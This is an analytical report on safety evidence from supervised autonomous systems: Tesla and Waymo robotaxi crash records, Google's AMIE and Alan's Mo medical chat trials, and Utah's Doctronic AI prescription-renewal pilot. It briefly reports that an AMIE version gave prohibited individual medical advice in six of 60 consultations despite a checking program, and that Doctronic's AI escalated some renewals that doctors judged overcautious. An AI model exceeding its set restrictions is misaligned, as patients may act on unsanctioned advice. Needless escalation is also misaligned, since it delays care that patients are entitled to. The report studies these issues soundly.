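The comparison with Waymo's record in Phoenix is more troubling for Tesla. Waymo's cars hit no stationary objects in 6.1 million miles, even in simulations of what would have happened without takeovers. Tesla's cars hit stationary objects six times in roughly a million miles while the software was driving, despite the monitors. Austin may have narrower streets and more obstacles than Phoenix, and Waymo may not have counted a tyre brushing a curb. But even without Tesla's two curb crashes, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

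Tesla did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment on these figures. Its executives have claimed the opposite about the related software that owners must supervise in their own cars. Tesla's finance chief reportedly called a car using that software "10x safer" than one driven by a person, according to a June 2026 letter from two senators (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

The senators object that Tesla compared crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed with a broader national category, crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow. Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with the much older US fleet. It counted a crash only if the software had been on within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. Tesla's figure therefore leaves out a crash that happens eight seconds after a driver takes over from the software during a dangerous manoeuvre, though NHTSA would count it.

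NHTSA's records on those customer cars are still hard to check. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records that remained redacted in November 2026, six months after Tesla released its robotaxi accounts.

### After the monitors left

Tesla began removing monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026. The most detailed crash count since then is in a commentator's newsletter, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). It counts 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data between July 2025 and September 2026, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The first crashes without a monitor appeared in May 2026.

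Motorhead estimates the driverless distance at nearly 2 million miles through September, which would mean one crash about every 83,000 miles, compared with one every 57,000 in the first months with monitors. Chance could easily explain the difference, and both distances are rough estimates. But if the figures are approximately right, the crash rate didn't rise sharply when the monitors left. The monitors may have been preventing few crashes, or better software may have made up for their absence. Tesla also chose when and where to run cars without monitors, and may have started with the easiest routes.

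Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Motorhead takes this as a sign that the cars were becoming less safe, but the fleet was also growing. In July, Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) cited tracking data showing about 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston. By October, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) put the number of 2026-model Tesla robotaxis at about 1,000, though some may not have been in service. If the cars drove three times as far in August as in July, the crash rate per mile did not change.

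That NHTSA document opens a review of a petition alleging that the robotaxis speed in active school zones, with links to three videos. It lists no crashes or injuries, so crash reports alone would have given a regulator no reason to look into it.

At least one driverless trip led to a reported injury. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September 2026 report from Dallas. A robotaxi carrying two riders drove over a pothole at 29 miles an hour, and one rider later said they had sought medical care. A monitor with a stop button probably would not have changed the outcome.

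Tesla's two-seat Cybercab crashed eight times in the two months after its service launched, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of these crashes happened in driverless service at no more than about 5 miles an hour. Two others caused injuries, both during high-speed tests with a test driver aboard. Because the supervised cars were doing the riskier driving, these injuries are not evidence that supervision is dangerous.

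Removing the monitors left Tesla more dependent on its remote drivers. Motorhead counts five crashes in which a remote driver was driving, three of them since 22 January. In four of the five, the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. In Houston in May, for example, a remote driver hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles an hour while helping a car out of a dead-end street.

Waymo says its remote staff never drive the cars. According to Electrek, the company told a senator that the staff give advice, which the car can reject, and that they had never used a tool for moving a stuck car forward at 2 miles an hour outside training. Motorhead found no crash in which a remote driver was in control in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

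Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff drive cars remotely, so five crashes don't show that remote driving is especially dangerous. Five crashes in 50 attempts would be alarming, while five in 50,000 might be better than leaving stuck cars in traffic. These crashes are also easy to miss in the reports, because in two of the five, only the written account showed that the driver was remote. While Tesla withheld those accounts, outsiders would have blamed the software for crashes a person had caused.

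### Injuries from hard braking

Supervisors can also get hurt without a crash. NHTSA's definition of a crash requires physical contact, so a safety driver who suffers whiplash when the car brakes unnecessarily doesn't appear in its data. TechCrunch found such injuries in records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025.

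Transdev, the contractor that employs Waymo's safety drivers, reported 11 injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. After one unexplained stop in Phoenix, a driver could not work for more than 150 days. Zoox safety drivers said cars braked for debris that wasn't there, or stopped abruptly when an internal fault shut down the driving system. Some told TechCrunch that the company's test cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

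Waymo replied that safety was its main priority and pointed to tens of millions of miles driven with people at the wheel. Zoox said that cars sometimes have to brake hard, and that the injuries were few compared with the distance driven. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that injuries rose as the companies, especially Waymo, drove more test miles. Injuries would rise with mileage even if the risk per mile stayed the same, and the press accounts don't give the mileage needed to check whether it did.

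False alarms would jolt passengers too, so these injuries are also evidence of how the cars would behave in service. Software that brakes at every uncertain detection will hurt some of the people inside. But suppressing false alarms is also risky, as Uber's one-second delay was in Tempe.

### What each company disclosed

| | Waymo, Phoenix | Tesla, Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | Totals with and without a safety driver | Cumulative robotaxi miles in a chart |
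| Contacts | All, however slight | Those that federal rules cover |
| Accounts of crashes | Published with the study, with diagrams of the worst | Withheld until May 2026 |
| Crashes that supervisors prevented | Estimated by simulation | Not in the crash reports |
| Remote driving | Not discussed in the study | Visible only when it ended in a crash |

Waymo's study shows what kinds of crashes its safety drivers were preventing and roughly how many. The estimate depends on Waymo's own simulation, which uses proprietary models of how other people react, so nobody outside the company could rerun it. Waymo also published the results after it had started driverless rides, too late for outsiders to weigh in on that decision.

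Outsiders could count Tesla's crashes from the first months, but for most of the supervised period they couldn't tell who had caused them. They can now see that most of the reported crashes with monitors aboard were minor and that other people caused about half. They still can't calculate a reliable crash rate, with or without monitors. Before it began removing the monitors, Tesla may have worked out how many crashes they were preventing, but outsiders can't check this from the public crash record.

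## Clinical studies with a doctor supervising each conversation

A medical chat leaves a complete transcript, so other doctors can check it for mistakes that the supervisor missed. Mistakes that a safety driver misses are much harder to find. In the Boston study of AMIE, other doctors checked the transcripts for such mistakes, and researchers also followed each patient's records for eight weeks.

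### How the AMIE study worked

The study ran from April to November 2025 at a Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center primary care practice with about 40,000 patients. AMIE used Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models, with detailed instructions but no extra medical training. The patients had booked urgent care visits, which are prompt appointments for new complaints, and chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand.

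AMIE asked about the patient's symptoms and history, then summarised its understanding so that the patient could correct it. It then suggested possible diagnoses and, if the patient asked, next steps to discuss at the visit. The clinician who saw the patient was supposed to read the transcript and a summary first. AMIE also drafted a separate, full plan of tests, treatment and follow-up, which only the researchers saw.

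Seven internal medicine doctors took turns supervising. The supervisor joined a video call with the patient, turned off their own camera and microphone, and read the conversation on the patient's shared screen. They had to interrupt if someone seemed in immediate danger of harm, if the AI seriously distressed the patient, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. As soon as the chat ended, the supervisor debriefed the patient on the same call, answering questions and correcting any errors. After a pilot with ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment as planned, reviewed all the data and left the protocol unchanged.

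The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part. Twenty never completed the consent form and six missed their chat, so 114 started the chat and 100 finished it. Seven dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the protocol, five because the study's systems failed, and two because they wanted to discuss something the study excluded. Two of the 100 then missed their clinic appointment, so most of the results cover 98 people.

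Recruitment was slower than expected, and midway through the study the researchers doubled the $25 payment for a chat. The volunteers were younger than the practice's usual patients. About half were under 50, while more than half of all urgent care visits were by people over 60.

### No safety stops, but several corrections

The supervisors did not stop any of the chats. Brodeur and colleagues describe three occasions when a supervisor added something during or just after a chat. One supervisor asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

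The three corrections come from the version the researchers released in March 2026. The peer-reviewed version appeared in The Lancet that October (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.6% to 8.5% with three corrections in 100 chats, and about 2% to 13% with six.

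In two of the three described cases, the supervisor covered something about emergencies that AMIE had missed. Neither patient came to harm, but the same omission could matter for another patient. If AMIE made such an omission in 2% of chats, and one in 50 of the affected patients had an emergency, there would be one dangerous case in every 2,500 chats. A trial of 100 chats would have about a 4% chance of including one, while a service that handled 40,000 chats would have about 16 such cases.

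The debrief probably also reduced the number of safety stops. A supervisor who will speak to the patient in ten minutes can wait until then to correct an error that might otherwise have justified a stop because it could lead to clinical harm. The absence of stops therefore means that the supervisors saw nothing too urgent to wait until the end of the chat. Within five days, nearly all the patients also saw a clinician, who could catch errors the supervisor had missed.

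Eight doctors later rated the transcripts. Three doctors rated each one, and none rated a chat they had supervised. They gave AMIE good marks for accuracy in all 95 chats where they could judge it. They found its questions about family history inadequate in four chats, about past illnesses in two and about medication in one. The supervisors therefore probably missed few glaring errors. But the published ratings are medians, so a dangerous mistake that only one of the three doctors spotted would not appear in the results. The eight raters were also co-authors of the study, which Google's parent company funded.

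The 100 chats also tested two systems. After 50 encounters, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because a shortage of computing power had made AMIE slow. The researchers expected the change to do little harm to quality. Still, with about 50 chats on each model, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of safety stops at about 6% for each model, compared with 3% for all 100 chats combined.

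Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the study excluded known pregnancy and mental health complaints. None of the participants needed emergency care, so the study did not show whether AMIE would have sent such a patient to hospital in time. An unsupervised system would have to make that decision by itself. The patients also knew a doctor was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this may have discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can lead language models to give unsafe answers.

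### How good the diagnoses were

Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's records and agreed on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list for 88 of the 98 patients (90%), in the top three for 73 (about 75%) and in first place for 55 (56%). These counts include diagnoses that were very close to the final one but not exactly the same, which account for eight of the 88.

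AMIE may have influenced some of the diagnoses used to judge it. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list before the visit. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 visits and had read AMIE's material before 44 of them. For 25 of those 44, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. If a clinician accepted a wrong suggestion from AMIE and the patient then recovered without further tests, the records would still show the suggestion as correct.

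The 46 cases confirmed by a test are better evidence. AMIE's accuracy was still high in these cases, though somewhat lower than in the unconfirmed ones. AMIE may have influenced the unconfirmed diagnoses, the patients who needed tests may have been harder to diagnose, or the difference could be due to chance.

AMIE's confidence would have been a poor guide to which patients needed a doctor's attention. The researchers logged AMIE's estimate of how likely each diagnosis was as the chat went on. Its confidence rose whether or not its leading diagnosis was correct, and by the end it was not significantly higher when the diagnosis was correct. If a developer removed the supervisor and relied on AMIE to escalate low-confidence cases, it would probably fail to escalate many of its wrong diagnoses.

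### Plans that no patient saw

The panel of eight also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians (mostly doctors, but also some nurse practitioners) who saw the patients, without knowing which were AMIE's. The table gives the number of patients, out of 98, for whom the median rating was at the top of the five-point scale or below its midpoint.

| What the panel rated | AMIE, top rating | Clinicians, top rating | AMIE, below midpoint | Clinicians, below midpoint |
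|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of diagnoses | 59 | 66 | 4 | 3 |
| Plan: safety | 86 | 87 | 2 | 0 |
| Plan: appropriateness | 64 | 74 | 4 | 0 |
| Plan: practicality | 73 | 91 | 2 | 0 |
| Plan: cost-effectiveness | 66 | 86 | 4 | 0 |

Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference between AMIE's plans and the clinicians' in safety or appropriateness, but the clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. When the panel compared whole plans side by side, it preferred the clinician's in 26 pairs and AMIE's in 25, and rated the other 47 pairs equal.

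The low ratings matter more for safety than the averages do. Two of AMIE's plans fell below the midpoint for safety, and none of the clinicians' did. Chance could easily produce a gap of two, but 98 patients are too few to rule out a real difference. The p-value for the difference in appropriateness was 0.1 after the researchers adjusted for making five comparisons, an adjustment that makes any single difference harder to call significant. Without it, the p-value would have been about 0.02, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

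The comparison favoured the clinicians in one respect, because they could examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. Brodeur and colleagues argue that having only the chat led AMIE to consider more possibilities and propose more tests. A language model rewrote every plan into the same format to hide its source, which may have lowered AMIE's scores. In a check of 30 cases, raters found that the rewriting had made three clinically significant changes to AMIE's output and none to the clinicians'.

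The disguise worked only partly. Panel members guessed the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were correct (59% of all cases), compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance.

No patient or clinician saw these full plans, so the absence of safety stops is evidence only about the chats, in which AMIE asked questions, suggested diagnoses and sometimes offered next steps to discuss at the visit. A version that gave its full plans directly to patients would need a new supervised trial, even if the software were otherwise the same.

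### The work of watching

Five of the seven supervisors agreed to be interviewed. They reported that most of the difficulty came before the chats, when they had to help some patients log in, share their screens and set up their microphones. Once the chats began, the supervisors mostly observed. Older patients took longer because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to describe.

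The study did not measure how attentive its supervisors were. They each watched a limited number of chats as part of a research project, which probably helped prevent complacency. A doctor who watched such chats all day for a year would be in a situation more like that of Uber's safety driver in Tempe.

The supervisors thought AMIE performed at about the level of a resident, a doctor still in specialist training. They worried about how it would handle urgent cases and that it might reinforce anxious patients' fears. They also warned that clinicians might rely on it too much or fixate on its first suggestion.

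The method of supervision also limited who could take part. Patients had to share their screen on a video call, so the study excluded anyone who had only a phone. About 7% of those enrolled still could not finish because of problems with their devices. A service without a supervisor would not need screen sharing and could accept phone users, but the trial provides no evidence about them.

Patients' opinions of AI improved after the chat and stayed higher after the clinic visit. They completed the post-chat survey after a doctor had debriefed them, so their answers may partly reflect that conversation. Even so, fewer than half thought AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy, or that it would keep their information confidential. Patient actors in earlier simulations had trusted it more.

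### Mo, an earlier trial with a control group

The AMIE study had no control group, so it can't show whether patients did better than they would have without the chat. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that had one. Alan, a French health insurer, lets members text medical questions to a doctor. In 2024 it added Mo, an assistant that combines language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, to this service. Alan opened Mo first to its employees, then to a small share of members, supervised by specially trained doctors, and finally to half its members.

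The trial ran from 30 September to 20 October 2024. Members started 1,566 conversations, and Mo set aside 640 because they concerned insurance or administration or contained signs of mental distress. The researchers randomly assigned the other 926, offering the patient Mo in 474 and sending the patient straight to a doctor in 452. Of the patients offered Mo, 340 accepted and 298 completed the conversation.

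A doctor had to rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes but, unlike the AMIE supervisors, did not have to read along live. The doctor could hide a message or stop Mo altogether, and had to contact the patient at the end to confirm or add to Mo's advice. Mo typically replied within seconds, patients took about a minute to answer, and a conversation contained about four messages from Mo. A typical exchange could finish in about five minutes, before the deadline for rating the first message. In such cases the final contact with the patient was the main safeguard, much like AMIE's debrief.

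The doctors rated 95% of Mo's 1,265 messages positively and 45 (3.6%) as poor. They hid three messages, none of which caused harm. They also rated 95% of the completed conversations good or excellent. About 5% contained an inaccuracy, which a doctor considered potentially dangerous in one conversation out of 298 (about 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval extending to nearly 2%).

Patients offered Mo gave slightly higher scores than the control group for satisfaction (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5) and clarity. Scores for trust and empathy were about the same. Only 17% of patients offered Mo left a rating, compared with 24% of the control group, so the small differences could be due to who chose to respond. Mo's speed may also have helped, because patients in the control group usually waited about five minutes for each reply from a doctor.

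The random assignment can't show whether Mo's conversations were safer than the control group's, because the doctors rated only the conversations that involved Mo. They found inaccuracies in 5% of those, but the control group's rate could be higher or lower. The doctors also rated the same conversations they had supervised, so an error that a doctor missed during the chat would probably be missing from the rating too. In the AMIE study, other doctors reread the transcripts.

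Mo's results are two years old, and its models are long out of date. Lizée and colleagues warn that three weeks may be too short to reveal rare but serious problems. Mo's design still fills a gap in the AMIE study. An AMIE trial that combined Mo's random assignment with AMIE's independent raters could compare the AI's error rate with that of doctors.

### Reviewing the case after the chat

Live supervision takes more of doctors' time than ordinary care, at least at first. In the AMIE study, one doctor watched the whole chat and another clinician then saw the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* tested a less time-consuming arrangement, with actors playing patients in 60 scripted cases. A version of AMIE took the history without giving individual advice, then wrote a medical note and a draft message with a diagnosis and next steps. An experienced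 doctor later reviewed both, edited them if necessary, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

A group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants took histories from the same actors under the same rules. The reviewing doctors did not know whether a case came from AMIE or from a person.

Doctors took about 40% less time to review one of AMIE's cases than doctors in an earlier study took to do a full consultation by text. If a consultation takes 20 minutes, a doctor could review five cases in an hour instead of seeing three patients. The saving might be smaller compared with a spoken consultation, since most doctors can talk faster than they type.

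The reviewers approved AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 cases (93%), sometimes after editing it, but independent doctors judged the final decision appropriate in only half the cases. When the decision was inappropriate, it was usually because the reviewer had not edited the note properly. Edits improved the diagnosis in four cases and made it worse in 13. A developer that measured safety by approvals would have greatly overestimated how well AMIE and the reviewer worked together. They still did better than either human group with its reviewers.

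Delayed review also depends on the AI keeping to its restrictions when no doctor is watching. A second AI program checked every message for individual medical advice before the patient saw it, but independent doctors still found such advice in six of the 60 consultations. The early-career doctors broke the rule more often, in 17. Without a live supervisor to correct the advice immediately, a patient might act on it before a reviewer reads it.

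A reviewer also can't ask a missing question until later, and a delay of three hours may be too long for a patient with chest pain. AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs that the researchers considered important for each case. The two human groups covered 40% and 52%, but AMIE still missed more than a third. The reviewers' common edits included advice about when a patient needed more urgent care, the same kind of gap that supervisors filled twice in Boston.

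Developers could avoid some of these delays by keeping a live supervisor only for patients with dangerous complaints and having the other conversations reviewed later. They would have to sort patients by symptoms or medical history, because AMIE's confidence did not distinguish its correct diagnoses from its wrong ones.

### Other live studies, and a larger randomised one

*Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models* describes a stricter arrangement for patients with a rare disease that attacks the optic nerves and spinal cord. Clinicians read every AI answer before the patient saw it and were ready to replace any that were unsafe or likely to cause anxiety, but found none. A research coordinator stayed with the patient, a specialist was on call, and a clinician spoke to each patient afterwards. With this design, an unsafe answer can reach the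 patient only if the clinician fails to recognise it. However, the patient has to wait for each reply, so the design suits questions about a known illness better than a long medical interview.

Brodeur and colleagues also mention Therabot, a mental health chatbot tested in a randomised trial published in 2025. Staff monitored all its responses and contacted patients after an inappropriate reply or an immediate safety concern. The trial is relevant to AMIE because mental health was one of the areas the Boston study left out.

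Palepu (2026), in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, describes a newer version of Google's AMIE that talks to patients by video and has so far been tested in simulated settings. Video could give the AI some of the information it lacked in Boston, such as how ill a patient looks. Video consultations would also be harder to supervise, because the doctor couldn't stop and reread a line as they can in a text chat.

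In March 2026, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam wrote that larger studies with controlled comparisons were coming. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), released that October, is far larger than the Boston study. Researchers invited 5,960 American adults to take part through the Google Health app and randomly assigned participants to one of two AI agents designed to prepare them for a doctor's visit, or to a chatbot with minimal instructions. Independent clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's, better suited to the patient's health, and about as safe. Participants who used the agents were also more likely to feel prepared for their visit than those who used the chatbot.

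That study compares chatbots with one another, so it doesn't show whether patients do better with an AI than without one. Participants answered the survey right after the conversation, before anyone could know whether the visit itself had gone better. If all three chatbots shared a dangerous weakness, such as failing to recognise an emergency, their safety ratings could still be similar.

A randomised trial measuring harm would be slow if a doctor had to supervise every AI chat live. Suppose ordinary care leads to a harmful delay for 4% of patients, and chatting with the AI beforehand cuts this to 2%. Researchers would need about 1,140 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Boston practice completed 100 chats in about eight months, so at that pace it would need about 15 years to recruit both groups. A trial could finish sooner if many clinics took part,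 or if doctors reviewed the chats later, which would also let patients use their phones.

There is even less evidence from after a chatbot's release. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* describes a literature search up to August 2026 that screened more than 3,700 records. Earlier reviews had consistently found that nobody was assessing patient chatbots after deployment, and the closest real-world evaluations of conversational medical AI had a physician supervising.

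## Utah's pilots of prescription renewal by AI

In the Boston study, almost every patient saw a clinician within days of chatting with AMIE. Utah is testing an arrangement with weaker safeguards, in which an AI renews prescriptions and doctors reduce their oversight in stages. The state announced the first pilot, with the company Doctronic, in January 2026. So far, the main published evidence of its safety is how often doctors agree with the AI.

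### What the state allowed

Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In October 2025, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed an agreement that exempts Doctronic from this rule for 12 months. The division promised not to act against the company for unlicensed practice, or against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. It also exempted the AI from a telehealth rule requiring providers to keep medical records and share them with patients. Patients keep their right to sue. Federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

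The agreement lists 192 drugs, including blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. It also includes melatonin and vitamin E, which Americans can buy without a prescription. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. It still includes metformin, for diabetes, and levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, even though the same memo names kidney tests for metformin and thyroid tests among the results that could improve a renewal decision.

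A patient who wants a renewal creates an account, proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The AI then checks Surescripts, a database that shows which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. Next, the patient answers questions about why they take the drug, whether it works and whether they have had side effects. Other questions cover allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent changes in health, and any blood tests the patient should have had. The AI either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

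### A threshold that moved

In the first phase, a doctor had to approve every renewal before it went to the pharmacy, although Fortune (2026) reported in January that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required". Under the signed agreement, that phase covered the first 250 patients. In phase two, doctors would review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the AI had issued it. In phase three, they would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

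Other accounts of these phases differ from the agreement. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will sample 10% of cases in phase two, but under the agreement the phase-two review covers every case, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's list of contract changes includes none to that review. Dinsmore gives the first threshold as 250 renewals of each drug class, followed directly by sampling. That threshold has changed since the agreement was written. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions within that group and the office has given its approval.

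The new threshold is much stricter for rarely requested drugs. If 4% of renewals are for blood thinners, doctors would have checked about ten blood thinner renewals before the whole list moved to phase two under a single threshold of 250 prescriptions, whereas now they must check 250. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. If the office uses those classes as its groups, the full list can't leave phase one until pharmacies have filled at least 2,250 prescriptions.

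The signed agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark, such as a minimum agreement rate. The office therefore has to decide whether a given rate is good enough.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or a need for new laboratory tests. The first doctor to review the recommendations agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information about the rest. Doctors considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

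| What the AI did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Escalated | Appropriate | 19 |
| Escalated | Overly cautious | 9 |

Doctors agreed with the AI's choice, whether to renew or to escalate, in about 85 of the 100 requests. But most requests were straightforward, and if the doctors would have renewed in the nine cases where they called the AI overly cautious, an AI that always recommended renewal would have matched them in about 75 requests. Doctronic's system did better than this, but by less than the 91% figure might suggest.

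In the same data, a doctor thought 25 of every 100 requests needed more attention. The AI escalated 19 of those 25, so it missed about a quarter. This share will matter more once doctors stop approving each renewal, because escalation by the AI will then be the main way a doctor sees a case before the patient gets the drug.

Press accounts of the results don't give the number of real requests the percentages are based on, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The agreement requires Doctronic to report the numbers to the state every month. If the AI handled 250 requests, it recommended renewal in 180, and the 95% confidence interval for the doctors' agreement is about 86% to 94%. With only 100 requests, the interval is about 82% to 96%.

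In a data sheet cited by TechTarget, the office said that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and that it isn't in a hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. That could save patients unnecessary delays, but it could also cause more misses. If tuning turned five of the nine overcautious escalations and two of the 19 appropriate escalations into renewals, the AI would miss eight cases per 100 requests instead of six. The agreement rate measured before the change would no longer apply.

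### The 97% figure

The state also published a higher figure, 97%, for the share of the AI's recommended renewals that at least one of two doctors considered appropriate. The second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had not approved the renewal. The AI recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests. The first doctor did not approve about six of these, and the second considered about four of those six appropriate, which left about two that neither doctor supported.

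As Fierce Healthcare describes the process, only the disputed cases went to a second doctor, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had also reviewed the 66 approved renewals and had doubts about 9% of them (about six), the same share as the first doctors, both doctors would have supported about 60 of the 72 renewals, or 83%.

The second doctors may well have been right, and the first ones too demanding. In slides prepared for a board, the State of Utah says that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The disputed cases can't establish that, because they were probably harder than average and the second doctor rejected the first doctor's view in about two-thirds of them. To measure how often doctors agree, the state would need two doctors to judge the same random sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation or each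 other's answers.

### Why agreement is not correctness

The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about something, or the patient didn't mention it, the doctor and the AI could make the same mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges in its memo that Surescripts gives only a record of filled prescriptions. A full medical record may also contain recent blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from a hospital stay.

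Suppose a hospital stops a patient's blood-pressure drug because it is damaging her kidneys, but she misunderstands and asks Doctronic to renew it. The prescription still looks active in the database and she reports no side effects, so the AI recommends renewal and the doctor approves. The trial records this as agreement between the AI and the doctor, even though the patient receives a drug that harms her.

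The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and their approvals help decide whether the company's product can expand. There is no evidence that this influenced them. But they were reviewing recommendations the AI had already made, which can cause automation bias. That risk and their employer's interest in the result are both reasons to have outsiders repeat the review.

A disagreement doesn't prove that the AI was wrong, either. In its application to the state, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent care consultations, which two of the company's founders helped write. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Experts reviewed the rest and judged that the AI had performed better in 36% of them. Its treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of all cases, compared with 91% for renewals in the pilot, although the tasks were different.

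Doctronic also rated the risk in each case where a doctor disagreed with its system. None was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. That is reassuring about the mistakes the doctors noticed, but the ratings leave out mistakes that both the doctor and the AI missed.

Following up on patients would be a better way to find missed cases. About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. Doctronic has to report any harm it learns of, but a patient who bleeds internally will go to a hospital, which may not know that an AI renewed the prescription. Researchers in the Boston study read each patient's records eight weeks later. The state could ask for a similar review, at least for the riskier drugs.

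### The call for suspension

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on the regulation of doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every refill needs a fresh judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients without that judgement may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

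Officials refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every refill. It also says that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and it invites the board to study the data with officials. The main argument, that a doctor reviews every refill, applies only to phase one. For the later phases, the letter says the AI must prove safe in each phase before the next one begins, but the strength of that assurance depends on what counts as proof.

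The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, made this point in a letter urging the board's chair to have the board oppose autonomous renewals until there is "clear, independently validated evidence" that they are safe, effective and equitable. Five months of agreement rates from the company's own doctors would not meet that standard.

The Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello, who wrote *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) for JAMA Health Forum, warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The campaign group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that doctors' review would become occasional instead of continuous, citing Mello's article and one by Gerke and colleagues in the New England Journal of Medicine.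 In Health Affairs, the physician Eric Bressman proposed a licensing system for medical AI, with common standards for when a system is ready for clinical use.

Mello also found the contract unclear about who would be responsible if the AI injured a patient. The office's 6 May memo partly supports this. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

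### Missing records and riskier drugs

Critics wanted Doctronic to see a patient's full medical record before renewing a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that ordinary care is often given without the full record too. Utah pharmacists, for example, can use the pharmacy's own records to issue an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed. Requiring the full record would also exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

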